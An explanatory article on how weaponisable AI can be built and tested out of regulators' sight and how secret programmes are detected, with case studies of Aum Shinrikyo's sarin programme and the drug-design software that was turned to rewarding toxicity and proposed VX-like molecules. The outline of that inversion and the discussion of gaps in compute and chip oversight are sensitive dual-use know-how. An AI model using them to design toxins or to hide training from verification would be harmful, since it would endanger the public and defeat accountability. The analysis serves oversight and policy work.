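# Secret development and testing of weaponisable AI: how it escapes oversight and how it is found

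## What secrecy, dual use and accountability mean here

Weaponisable AI is artificial intelligence that could, with little further work, cause serious harm itself or materially help someone cause it. Companies, armed forces, government agencies and private groups can build and test such systems without any regulator, legislature or court knowing. Some hide the work, but more often no rule requires them to tell anyone. Much of what researchers know about how secret work comes to light predates AI. It comes from arms control, where states have cheated on treaties for decades, and from research on corporate fraud, where the data are better.

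A hypothetical security company with sixty employees trains a model to find flaws in software and write code that exploits them, then tests it on a private network that mimics a hospital's. This is internal testing, which means running a model inside the organisation that built it, before release or without any release. The company rents its compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI, from a cloud provider. Over a weekend, the model breaks into the mock hospital's network eleven times. The engineers report the flaws to the software's makers, who can fix them, and tell nobody else. The engineers may have done nothing wrong, but the company now has a model that could break into real hospitals' networks.

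Models of this kind exist. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests that the security firm Irregular ran on real software and hardware. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 39% on the hard challenges, compared with 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top tier.

### Dual-use and weaponisable AI

*Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) traces the term "dual use" to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which used it in the 1990s for technologies that underlay weapons of mass destruction but also had peaceful purposes. Export-control officials still use it in roughly that way, for anything with both civilian and military uses. A broader sense covers any technology with a good or harmless main purpose and a possible harmful one, military or not. The broader sense fits the security company better, because a criminal gang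 would want its model as much as an army would. Dual-use AI is therefore AI made for, or capable of, both peaceful and harmful purposes.

Almost all technology is dual use to some degree, as the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe point out in *Dual Use Deception*, so a rule that covered all dual-use AI would cover nearly all AI. "Weaponisable" is narrower. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, define AI weaponisation as the "intentional employment or objective immediate capability" of a system to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, to give one side an asymmetric advantage in conflict, or to materially help with either. The test of intent separates a terrorist group from a toxicologist who studies the same poisons. But intent is hard to prove, and the harm may have happened by the time anyone proves it, so a system also qualifies if it has the immediate capability, whatever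 its developer intended.

Gupta and Reddie limit this to cases where the harm is immediate or achievable with small changes. They exclude, for example, a model that monitors crops, because making it spot military targets would mean retraining or rebuilding much of it. The security company's model, by contrast, needs no changes. A model's size does not matter, and they note that Ukrainian forces use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on modest hardware.

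The definition is imprecise. "Asymmetric advantage" covers AI for logistics and intelligence analysis, which stretches the idea of a weapon a long way, while a test of serious harm would exclude most of these uses. Nobody has quantified "small changes" either. As retraining gets cheaper, more changes count as small, so a stored system can become weaponisable without anyone altering it.

### Why the technology does not show the intent

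An inspector who examined the security company's model would learn what it can do but very little about what it is for. Vaynman and Volpe call the ease of telling military from civilian uses "distinguishability". They judge it by physical characteristics, how far the military and civilian paths of development diverge, patterns of deployment, and how fast an owner could convert one use to the other. A battleship is easy to distinguish on all of these criteria because it has heavy guns and armour, is built differently from a cargo ship, and is deployed differently, and neither ship can be quickly converted into the other. An AI model is much harder to distinguish because the defensive and offensive versions may be the same file on the same servers, with no conversion to observe.

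Arms control negotiators faced this problem in 1978, when the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused because they regarded it as a civilian craft, but they struggled to devise a way for the Soviets to verify that. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to be at least as difficult to verify, because distinguishing it from civilian AI would require access to the systems' inner workings. They expect states to resist giving that access because the same technology is used in so much else that states want to protect.

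Even full access to a laboratory might not show whether it intends to build a weapon. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) regularly tests whether AI agents can reach protected data on simulated networks; one exercise involved 122 runs across seven models. A weapons laboratory could run the same test and record the same results. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI also thinks the ability to mount cyberattacks is increasingly a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy. If so, a laboratory can have a model capable of cyberattacks without anyone there having decided to build one, and investigators looking for that decision will find nothing. Evidence of intent, where it exists, is mostly in contracts, messages and sworn testimony rather than in the model.

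### Covert, undisclosed, classified and exempt work

Calling the company's test "secret" does not establish whether anyone had a right to be told about it. The same test can fall under four different conditions.

| Condition | Meaning | The company's test as an example | Does the secrecy break a law? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covert | The organisation conceals work from an authority that is entitled to know of it | Its licence requires a report of every such test, and it files none | Yes, the duty to report |
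| Undisclosed | The organisation keeps work from the public, and no law requires disclosure | It publishes nothing about the test | No |
| Classified | The law makes the work secret, but a limited set of authorised overseers knows of it | It runs the test for a defence ministry, whose cleared auditors can see the results | No |
| Exempt | A law leaves the work out because of its purpose, size, stage or place | The law covers only released models, and it has released nothing | No |

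The last column concerns the secrecy alone. An undisclosed test becomes a crime if the model escapes and attacks a real hospital, and a classified weapon can violate the laws of war. Covert work is different because the concealment is itself the offence. The standard example is the biological weapons programme of the Soviet Union, which had joined the convention banning such weapons and hid the work from the other parties.

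The conditions overlap, and work can move from one to another. The company's test might be both exempt and undisclosed. A classified programme becomes covert if its managers hide it from the people cleared to oversee it. This is a concern with special access programmes, the most tightly restricted American classified work.

Rules can create exemptions without stating them. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, observed that almost no existing model reached that threshold, so the order in effect left current military uses of commercial models outside its reporting duties, though no clause exempted them. Legislators like such thresholds because officials can measure compute but not intent. The AI laws of Europe and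 California also have gaps.

Classified work is lawful and has overseers, at least on paper, but it escapes most of the accidental scrutiny that other AI gets. In *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*, Sullivan (2026) points out that judges notice when a chatbot invents legal citations, and applicants sue when a hiring tool discriminates. In military work, Sullivan writes, classification keeps the data from independent evaluators, the state secrets privilege can keep a failure out of court, and judges tend to defer to the executive's account. Even the Pentagon's AI Acceleration Strategy has classified annexes.

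### The accountability chain

Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament or regulator. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This works only if the forum already knows there is something to ask about, which is the hard part when the work is secret. It therefore helps to split the process into four steps.

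- **Duty.** Some rule obliges the organisation to report, to seek permission or to refrain.
- **Detection.** Somebody outside the circle of secrecy notices the work.
- **Attribution.** Investigators tie the work to a particular organisation, and if possible to the people who decided on it.
- **Consequence.** The organisation loses something that matters to it, such as money, a licence or its managers' liberty.

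If one step fails, the rest fail. If a newspaper reveals the security company's test while the test is exempt, the company may suffer bad publicity and a legislature may write a new law, but no court can punish the company for the old test. Detection and attribution can also be separate problems. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) treats a hidden cluster of AI chips as a detection problem, and a training run split across several firms or countries as an accounting and attribution problem, because each firm may see only its own share.

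Arms-control experts learned about the final step from its failures. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a state unless it fears consequences that outweigh what it gains by cheating. A penalty that only restores the old balance is too weak, because a state that cheats gains if it escapes detection and is no worse off than before if it is caught. Forty years later, Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, added that the evidence has to persuade people who would rather not act. The United States, for example, bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan and then failed to convince critics that the plant had engaged in weapons work. Timing also matters, perhaps more for AI than for missiles. Daley notes that a regime that discovers a forbidden training run after someone has copied the model provides information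 but no warning.

### Who notices

Some institutions have the job of detecting secret AI work. Licensing offices and regulators rely on mandatory reports, so they can see honest firms but have only a missing record where a dishonest firm should have reported. Inspectors can enter facilities, which often settles the question. Vaynman and Volpe quote a document in which an American official remarked in 1967 that states could often locate nuclear facilities from outside but usually could not tell what went on in them. Intelligence services intercept messages, follow money and recruit informants, though *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes AI research as harder to spot than earlier weapons programmes, since only chips and data centres leave much physical trace. Courts become involved late, but they can compel documents and testimony.

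Other detectors come across the work while doing something else. Suppliers see orders and usage, as the security company's cloud provider does. But if the company had started from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, that model's developer would see nothing. Insiders know the most but risk their careers by speaking. Journalists piece together fragments of information from insiders, public records and rivals. Victims notice the harm once it reaches them.

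Corporate fraud gives some idea of how the two groups compare. In the working paper *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) credited employees with revealing 19% of frauds at large American companies, industry regulators with 16%, and the media and auditors with 14% each. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which had the plainest duty to look, revealed 6%. Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules, people with an explicit mandate found only 35% of the cases; afterwards they found slightly more than half. Dyck and colleagues (2010), summarising a version that covers 216 alleged frauds, add that employees who blow the whistle seem to lose outright by doing so, unless they can bring a suit that pays them a share of the money recovered.

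Tips matter just as much in fraud against organisations, which is mostly smaller and more domestic. They uncovered 43% of the 2,402 cases in the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' survey, *Reporte a las Naciones 2026*. More than half of the tips came from employees and almost a third from customers and vendors. The typical fraud had run for twelve months when it was discovered.

These figures probably overstate the chance of detecting secret AI work. Fraud takes money from somebody, and investors, short-sellers and employers all have reason to look for it. A weaponisable model still in a laboratory has not yet harmed anyone, so there are no victims with a reason to look for it.

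### The cases nobody found

Researchers can study only the secret programmes that someone found. They can learn from these cases how secrecy fails, but not how often, because programmes that stayed secret can't be counted. The known cases also over-represent programmes that hurt people, employed many people, or were run by states that lost a war.

Fraud researchers have managed to put a bound on the missing part. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, start from an identity:

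Pr(fraud) = Pr(fraud and caught) ÷ Pr(caught, given fraud)

Estimating how many firms commit fraud means dividing the share that are caught by the chance that a fraud comes to light. The first figure is on record, but nobody knows the second. In late 2001 the Enron scandal brought down its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which had audited about a fifth of large listed American companies. All of those companies then faced new auditors and a suspicious press. Dyck and colleagues looked only at frauds that had begun before the collapse, and assumed, after checking, that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other firms. On that assumption, the rate at which old frauds surfaced at other firms, divided by the rate at Andersen's former clients, gives the share of frauds detected in normal times. For example, if old frauds surfaced at 1% of other firms and 3% of Andersen's former clients,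 ordinary scrutiny would catch a third of frauds.

The paper's best estimate is about a third (0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 0.45). This is an upper bound, because even the extra scrutiny must have missed some frauds. The estimate also depends on the measure, ranging from 0.29 for frauds that auditors detected to 0.52 for cases in which the Commission took enforcement action. All the cases are alleged frauds. The paper notes that only a court can prove intent, and the companies settled before any verdict.

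Secret AI work has had no equivalent of Andersen, and the nearest substitute is to count chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), analysts can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them, and could probably trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That limits how large a hidden cluster could be, but doesn't show that one exists. Hiding even a facility of 100,000 H100-equivalents (each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip) would be difficult but not impossible. Verification, which means using inspections or other evidence to check that a party keeps to a rule, can make a large hidden programme less likely. It does much less about a small one, and the security company's model might need only a few racks of rented machines.

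## Aum Shinrikyo: how police missed a private weapons programme

On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, released the nerve agent sarin on five Tokyo subway trains, killing 14 people and injuring more than 6,000. The attack did not involve AI, but Aum is the best documented private organisation to have secretly developed and tested weapons meant for mass killing. Researchers can draw on criminal trials, a US Senate inquiry, interviews with members in prison and, since 2025, the recollections of the official who supervised the police investigation. No private AI programme has left a comparable record. For Aum, researchers can work out who knew of each warning sign, from what date, and what they did about it.

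### A religious group with a billion dollars

Shoko Asahara, a yoga teacher, built the group in the 1980s and taught that the world would soon end. In February 1990 he and 24 followers stood for parliament and lost badly. Bleek suggests in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that this defeat turned the group from preparing to survive the apocalypse to trying to bring it about. About a dozen leaders carried out the crimes themselves. Ordinary members helped staff the weapons facilities, probably often without knowing what they were making.

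The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a staff report, puts Aum's assets at under 430 million yen (about $4.3 million) in 1989 and over 100 billion yen (about $1 billion) six years later. Members gave the group their savings and houses, and it ran computer shops, noodle restaurants and a babysitting firm. Aum also used its computer retailer, Maha Posya, as a front company. It bought a sheep station in Australia and gas masks in the United States under that name, so the buyer appeared to be a computer business to anyone who handled the orders.

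### Warning signs, 1993 to 1994

In June 1993 about a hundred people in Tokyo's Koto ward complained of foul fumes from an Aum building. Aum members were spraying what they hoped was anthrax from the roof. Police took samples, Bleek reports, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. No resident had fallen ill, so the officers had little reason to suspect more than a nuisance. Takashi Kakimi, who took over the Criminal Affairs Bureau of the National Police Agency (NPA) that September, told The Japan Times (2025) that the police did not then recognise Aum as dangerous.

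The same month, Asahara flew to Perth with 24 followers and so much excess baggage that Australian customs officers searched the whole party. They seized chemicals, including acid in containers marked as hand soap. A court fined two members about $1,750 each for carrying dangerous goods on an aircraft. According to the Senate staff, several Australian bodies dealt with the group separately over the following months. The immigration department, acting on information from the federal police, refused Asahara another visa. The board that supervises grazing land inspected the group's property, Banjawarn Station, found fouled wells and insisted on an Australian manager, who saw no experiments. None of these bodies was looking for a weapons test. Mick Palmer, a former federal police official, recalls in the Cult Education Institute's *How close did the Aum cult come to getting a nuclear bomb?* that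 the police had "no idea at all what Aum was".

Aum sold Banjawarn Station in July 1994. The new owners found chemicals and Japanese papers, and called in the police in March 1995, after news of the Tokyo subway attack. Tests on soil and wool showed traces of sarin around some 29 dead sheep. The Senate staff regard it as confirmed that Aum tested sarin on the sheep. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who later interviewed Aum prisoners, told VICE that he could believe it but put it in the "unknown category", because he never obtained the Australian police report. A test seems likely, since the authorities also found a Japanese document titled "Banjawarn Station" with marks for classifying dead and injured sheep.

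On the night of 27 June 1994, Aum released sarin beside a judges' dormitory in Matsumoto, Nagano prefecture, to stop three judges from ruling against it in a land dispute. Eight people eventually died. The Nagano police suspected a resident named Kono, who kept chemicals at home, although none of these could have produced sarin. The police did not formally apologise until 2002, according to *The Sentencing of Asahara*.

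Yet within a month the same force had a better lead. It had traced purchases of sarin ingredients to an Aum front company, as the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan (FCCJ) recounts. According to Nippon.com's review of Kakimi's book, *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?* (2025), Kakimi learned from the head of the Nagano police in early August that an Aum affiliate had bought such chemicals and that the casualties included a judge in a civil case about Aum. The purchases proved little by themselves, because the chemicals had lawful uses, and detectives also had the case against Kono to pursue.

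On 9 July, less than two weeks after the Matsumoto attack, a strong smell spread around Aum's compound at Kamikuishiki, in Yamanashi prefecture, and plants nearby died. Police went to the compound but dropped the matter when Aum refused to let them in. The complaint reached the NPA at the end of September through the police of a third prefecture, Kanagawa. They were investigating the 1989 disappearance of Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for families opposed to Aum, and had found a reference to sarin in an Aum newsletter that predated the Matsumoto attack. Asahara had also publicly claimed, in a sermon in April 1994, that aircraft were spraying his followers with sarin.

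On 7 October the NPA ordered the Nagano and Yamanashi forces to collect soil near the compound. A Nagano detective went dressed as a hiker picking wild vegetables. On 16 November the agency's laboratory reported sarin residue in the samples. A single national agency now knew about the purchases, the link to the judge, the newsletter and the complaint about fumes, and it had physical evidence.

### The 124 days after the soil test

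The Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to 'go on the offensive'* (2025), which draws on interviews with Kakimi, dates the events that followed. On 25 November his bureau drew up a plan to search Aum's premises within two to three months, with 600 investigators. The legal grounds would be the unlawful confinement of a former nurse in Yamanashi and of an innkeeper in Miyazaki. On 15 December the agency's leaders discussed the plan for an hour and decided a search was premature. On 24 February 1995 the bureau settled on early March and raised the number of investigators to about 3,000. Four days later Aum members abducted a notary's employee in Tokyo, which gave the Tokyo police a case of their own. On 17 March the two bodies effectively chose 22 March for the search. They met again on 19 March but could not agree on the arrangements.

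The Yomiuri Shimbun, a national newspaper, had already reported the sarin residue on its front page on New Year's Day, alerting Aum to what the police had found. That month an American analyst, Kyle Olson, argued that the Matsumoto attack had been a rehearsal by unnamed terrorists and that the next sarin attack would hit the Tokyo subway. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that, a few days before the subway attack, police borrowed gas masks and protective suits from the armed forces and trained with them.

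Asahara ordered the subway attack to prevent a raid he expected, according to Japan's Ministry of Justice. The Senate staff saw documents indicating that members of the armed forces had warned him, and Kakimi writes that six followers were serving in the Tokyo police. The police searched the compound on 22 March as planned, but their slow preparations had given Aum a reason to attack and the time to do it.

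### Why the police did not act sooner

Aum had been a recognised religious corporation since August 1989. The status brought tax breaks, and the law barred officials from investigating a group's "religious activities or doctrine". Japanese officials and experts told the Senate staff that this made investigating a religious group nearly impossible in practice, even for crimes. The record suggests that the law discouraged the police more than it bound them. They arrested three Aum leaders over a fraudulent land purchase in autumn 1990, and they carried out more than 500 raids in the months after the subway attack, while Aum was still a recognised religion. Kakimi also did not mention religious status among the reasons he gave the Asahi for the delay. Religious status better explains police inaction in the early years, when parents complained that Aum was kidnapping and assaulting recruits.

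The division of the police explains more. Each Japanese prefecture has its own force, and the NPA coordinates them. Nagano police knew about the chemical purchases, Yamanashi police knew about the fumes, Kanagawa police knew about the newsletter and the missing lawyer, and Tokyo police had the untested samples. Each sign had a possible innocent explanation, so a force that saw only one could reasonably do little.

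A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this scattering of evidence can matter. Suppose one group in 10,000 is making a nerve agent, and each of four independent signs is ten times as common among those groups as among others. A police force that knows of one sign should put the chance that a group is making a nerve agent at about one in a thousand, which hardly justifies a raid. An agency that knows of all four should put it at about one in two.

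Divided jurisdiction also slowed the response. The NPA wanted Tokyo's elite investigators for the raid, but those investigators had no jurisdiction until the abduction in February. This cannot explain the whole delay, because the NPA held most of the important evidence by mid-November.

No Japanese statute specifically banned making or possessing sarin until April 1995, and Japan had signed but not yet ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. In the accountability chain, detection and attribution had largely succeeded, but no specific duty existed for Aum to break. That is probably why the November plan relied on the confinement cases, even though Kakimi told the Asahi that police lacked enough evidence for arrests in them. With a ban in force, police could have sought a warrant based on the soil samples.

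Still, the police may not have needed a ban to search. Prosecutors later charged four members who had helped to build the sarin plant with conspiracy to commit murder, and Kakimi now thinks that the suspicion of sarin could have justified an earlier search. The remaining explanation for the delay is caution. The police feared for the lives of officers who would have to enter a sarin plant, and they needed protective clothing from the Defense Agency. Kakimi blames "indecision". His account of his own conduct, given thirty years later, calls for some care, but an official trying to defend himself would be more likely to blame the law.

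### What Japan changed

Parliament banned the production and possession of sarin within weeks of the attack. It gave officials more power to question religious corporations in December 1995, and in 1996 it allowed prefectural police to pursue organised crime beyond their borders. The government revoked Aum's recognition in October 1995, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), but in 1997 a panel decided against outlawing the group under the Anti-Subversive Law. A 1999 law authorised continued surveillance, but it applies only to organisations that have already committed indiscriminate mass murder, so it would not have covered Aum before Matsumoto. Of these reforms, the sarin ban would have made the most difference in November 1994, because it makes the weapon itself grounds for a search.

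### Did technical difficulty protect the public?

Aum's biological weapons killed nobody. To find out why, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) interviewed and wrote to former leaders of the group, some of them on death row, for *Aum Shinrikyo*, a study for the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Apparently nobody had questioned these leaders in detail about the biological programme before. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the study, explains that the Japanese authorities were more interested in the chemical weapons, which had caused casualties.

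In 1990 Aum members drove trucks around the Tokyo area and sprayed a liquid they believed was botulinum toxin near the parliament, the Imperial Palace, Narita airport and two American naval bases. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, and the authorities noticed nothing. The anthrax Aum used in 1993 was a vaccine strain, and some members inhaled it without harm. The most likely explanation for both failures is that Aum never had a dangerous strain, although Bleek expects that it would have had trouble at later stages too. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig remarked that such work takes "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab". The head of Aum's programme had studied virology and had little experience with bacteria.

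Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, concluded that mass-casualty bioterrorism may be far harder than many people had claimed. On this view, technical difficulty protected the public more than oversight did. That is plainly true of the biological programme, since the police missed the 1990 attacks altogether.

Technical difficulty might not stop a better-run group. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development* (Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith, 2016) attributes Aum's engineering failures to fantastical thinking, ideological constraints and capricious leadership. Bleek also thinks bungling mattered about as much as the inherent difficulty of the work. The chemical programme did kill people, and The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* (2018) argues that with a little more time or luck Aum could have killed tens of thousands. Experts told the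 Senate staff that the subway attack could have killed a similar number if Aum had not made mistakes in preparing and releasing the sarin.

Routine police work also seems to have set Aum's weapons programme back twice, although the police did not know the programme existed. In 1990, they made arrests in a fraud case over land where Aum was building a chemical weapons facility. Aum took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming, dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, and did not resume serious work until 1992. In July 1994, police visited Aum while investigating a bad smell. Aum then apparently destroyed the truck from the Matsumoto attack, which was its only tested means of spraying sarin. It therefore had to improvise in Tokyo, which may have saved many lives. The biological weapons failed because the work was difficult, but the police deserve some of the credit for the failures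 on the chemical side.

### Signs that software would not give

A group that built a weaponisable AI model in secret would produce far fewer signs of this kind.

| Sign in the Aum case | Who held it | Nearest counterpart for software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fumes and residue in Tokyo, June 1993 | Police in Tokyo | None |
| Chemicals in baggage at Perth, September 1993 | Australian customs | Usually none, because software need not cross a border in luggage |
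| Dead sheep at Banjawarn, found to carry sarin traces in 1995 | No authority until the new owners called the police | None, if the test stays on a private network |
| The Matsumoto attack, June 1994 | Nagano police | A break-in at a real organisation |
| Purchases of chemicals, traced by July 1994 | Nagano police | Orders for chips or rented compute |
| Fumes and dead plants at the compound, July 1994 | Yamanashi police | None |
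| References to sarin in a newsletter and a sermon, 1994 | Kanagawa police and Aum's own audience | Messages, documents and public statements |
| Sarin residue in soil, November 1994 | The NPA | None |
| The abduction in Tokyo, February 1995 | Tokyo police | Other crimes by the same group |

The warning signs from Aum that would also appear in a secret AI programme come mostly from people and money, and some would be weaker. Few customers have a reason to buy the ingredients of a nerve agent, but thousands of ordinary companies rent compute. An AI break-in at a real organisation would be as visible as the sarin attack in Matsumoto, but by then the harm would have begun.

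People with no connection to Aum, such as neighbours, farmers and the new owners of a sheep station, also came across the physical signs without knowing what they were. The soil at the station, Banjawarn, still held traces of sarin at least eight months after Aum had sold the land. By contrast, when a developer tests a model on its own network, the main record is the log files on its own machines, and the developer decides how long to keep them.

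## The drug-discovery AI that designed toxic molecules

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small private company in Raleigh, North Carolina, uses software to look for drugs against rare and infectious diseases. In 2020 the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked the company for a talk on how such software could be misused. To prepare, its scientists had their own program design poisons. In under six hours the program produced about 40,000 candidate molecules, including the nerve agent VX. Nobody outside the company could have noticed, and the experiment is known only because the scientists chose to describe it.

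### A talk for a Swiss conference

The invitation came from Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Since 2014 it has run the Spiez CONVERGENCE conferences with a security research centre at the university ETH Zurich. The organisers pick speakers whose research might affect the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, according to *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022). Many speakers have never considered what harm their work could do. Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins wrote that "the thought had never previously struck us" in their paper on the experiment, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022. Urbina and Ekins worked for the company, Lentzos for King's College London and Invernizzi for Spiez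 Laboratory.

The program normally penalises molecules that it predicts to be toxic, and the team made it reward them instead. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the job ran overnight on a 2015 Mac. The output included VX, other known chemical weapons and many new molecules, some of which the program predicted to be more toxic than VX. Urbina told the magazine that the work "wasn't any different from something we had done before".

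These ratings were only predictions, and nobody made or tested any of the molecules. Urbina and Ekins were uneasy about having run the program at all, and decided not to narrow the list further. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer-drug research, seems right to take the experiment as evidence that a drug-design system is easy to redirect, not that these particular molecules are toxic.

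### What the authors withheld, and whom they told

The published paper leaves out details of the method, though the journal's reviewers could see them. Ekins describes the editing in his lecture slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*. The authors cut some material, Spiez Laboratory approved the text before they submitted it, and the editor and reviewers then cut more. Publication took five months, and the journal released the paper by accident before telling the authors. All of this depended on the judgement of the people involved. Spiez Laboratory is a government body but has no authority over a company in North Carolina.

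The company apparently did not have to tell anyone before the run. A government funder, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), had paid for some of its machine-learning software, but American policies on dual-use research at the time covered work with listed pathogens and toxins. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) quotes the researchers as saying that thinking about misuse "is not even required for machine learning research".

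The company had nobody to report the run to, and nobody outside was monitoring it. The company owned both the software and the computer, so no cloud provider or model developer could see the job.

People learned of the run afterwards, because they had invited the researchers to speak or had read about the work. Scientists and officials at the 2021 conference heard first, followed by White House staff in March 2022. In June, Ekins spoke to the Australia Group, through which governments coordinate export controls on chemical and biological materials. The FBI also telephoned at some point. Ekins lists these contacts as "professional interest", and nothing in the list suggests that the law required any of them, so the run was undisclosed and exempt from mandatory disclosure, but not covert.

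### How much a list of molecules matters

Critics replied that someone with a list of toxic molecules would still have to make a substance, test it and find a way to deliver it. The most detailed version of this argument is a blog post by von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, which accepts that anyone in computational drug design could have done the same. It argues, however, that the models cannot reliably predict whether a molecule is practical to make, that toxicity is only one of the properties a weapon needs, and that existing agents are lethal enough that few people have much reason to look for new ones. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly failed to turn theory into practice.

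Both critics doubted the case for new rules. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought regulation could be premature. Von Csefalvay argued that it would hamper honest researchers without stopping a determined state.

Brackmann and colleagues, who organised the conference, call the experiment a wake-up call but add, citing a critical letter to the journal by M. M. Blum, that established agents would be easier to use than new ones. Invernizzi, who co-wrote the original paper, also helped to write this assessment, and so had accepted part of the criticism within six months. Aum Shinrikyo's history also supports the critics, since the group killed with sarin, which chemists had known about for decades.

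The researchers did not say that they had a weapon. Urbina and Ekins described the work to Scientific American as a first step in drawing attention to misuse, and Ekins stressed that the tools are valuable. That July, *A teachable moment for dual-use* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022), a letter to the same journal, returned to the subject and, judging by its title, presented it as a lesson. The researchers' more substantial answer concerns synthesis, the step after design. Many companies synthesise chemicals to order, a trade the paper describes as "poorly regulated, with few if any checks", so someone with a list of toxic molecules might not need to make them personally.

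Advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the global ban, partly agree. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that making such agents illicitly has long required practical skill, ingredients and specialised equipment. Software now helps with some of the planning, and "cloud laboratories" carry out experiments for remote customers. The think tank RAND has identified 15 organisations that run such laboratories. The advisers think these changes lower the barriers, but do not claim that they remove them.

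The critics are probably right that this list posed little danger. But if, as they argue, the experiment was trivial for anyone in the field, other people may have run it too, for worse reasons, and no authority would know.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997 and has 193 member states, which promise never to "develop, produce, otherwise acquire, stockpile or retain chemical weapons" or help anyone else do so. Any toxic chemical can count as a chemical weapon, and so can its ingredients, whether or not they are on a list. *The Blurred Lines Between New Psychoactive Substances and Potential Chemical Weapons* explains that this depends largely on the purpose, since farmers use chemicals related to nerve agents as insecticides. One of the company's new molecules would be a chemical weapon if someone made it to poison people, but not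 if a laboratory made a little of it to test an antidote.

It is less clear whether the ban covers a computer file. The treaty defines chemical weapons as chemicals, munitions and equipment, and a list of structures is none of these. But "develop" is a broad term, and a person who compiled such a list as the first stage of a real plot might well be developing a weapon. The treaty also requires its members to criminalise the same acts by people under their jurisdiction. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had no such plan, so the ban did not apply to it. Even where the ban does apply, it does not require anyone to report a calculation.

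The treaty's reporting duties fall on states. A new member must submit its first declaration within 30 days of joining, according to the OPCW's *Article I*, a summary page on the treaty's articles. Members then regularly declare facilities and activities that involve certain chemicals, and inspectors visit some of the sites. Governments generally need figures from a company for these declarations if it makes, uses or trades more than a set quantity of a listed chemical. Any member can also request an inspection of a site in another member state, but it needs a reason to suspect that site first.

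These lists are much narrower than the ban. *The Blurred Lines Between New Psychoactive Substances and Potential Chemical Weapons* notes that the developers of the Novichok nerve agents deliberately avoided listed compounds. A newly designed molecule will usually be unlisted too. Declarations are also slow to process. The OPCW advisers report that about 90 states send them and that nearly a third of those states use non-standard formats, some handwritten, which staff have to type in. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, writes that the United States has also halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

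### Where each rule begins

National rules add duties at other steps. Controls on chemical purchases first apply when a chemical is ordered or exported, at which point a supplier or licensing office can ask who the buyer is. Research funding rules apply only to researchers who seek public money, starting when they submit a proposal. The table lists the main rules as of late 2026 and the step at which each first applies. The last two concern biology, where the United States has been more active.

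| Rule | Step at which it first applies | Who has to act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The treaty's ban on developing chemical weapons | Any step, once somebody intends a weapon | Everyone must refrain, but nobody has to report |
| Controls on chemical sales and exports | An order for a controlled chemical, or its shipment abroad | Suppliers, exporters and some buyers |
| The treaty's declarations and inspections | Making, using or trading a listed chemical above a set quantity | Companies inform their government, which informs the OPCW |
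| US funding policy of July 2026 | A proposal to create or modify a dangerous biological agent | Researchers with federal funding |
| US policy on DNA orders of November 2026 | An order for synthetic DNA or equipment to make it | Suppliers, and customers with federal life-science funding |

Apart from the ban itself, every rule in the table applies only when there is a chemical, a biological agent or a plan to obtain one. The critics' point that the hard steps come after design is therefore also the best defence of the present system, because its controls are at those steps. That defence weakens if fewer of the steps stay visible. The OPCW advisers warn that when a customer designs a molecule with software and has a remote laboratory make it, monitoring purchases of chemicals and equipment may give "only a partial picture". The customer buys a service, and the laboratory buys the chemicals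 as part of its ordinary business.

### Rules and safeguards in 2026

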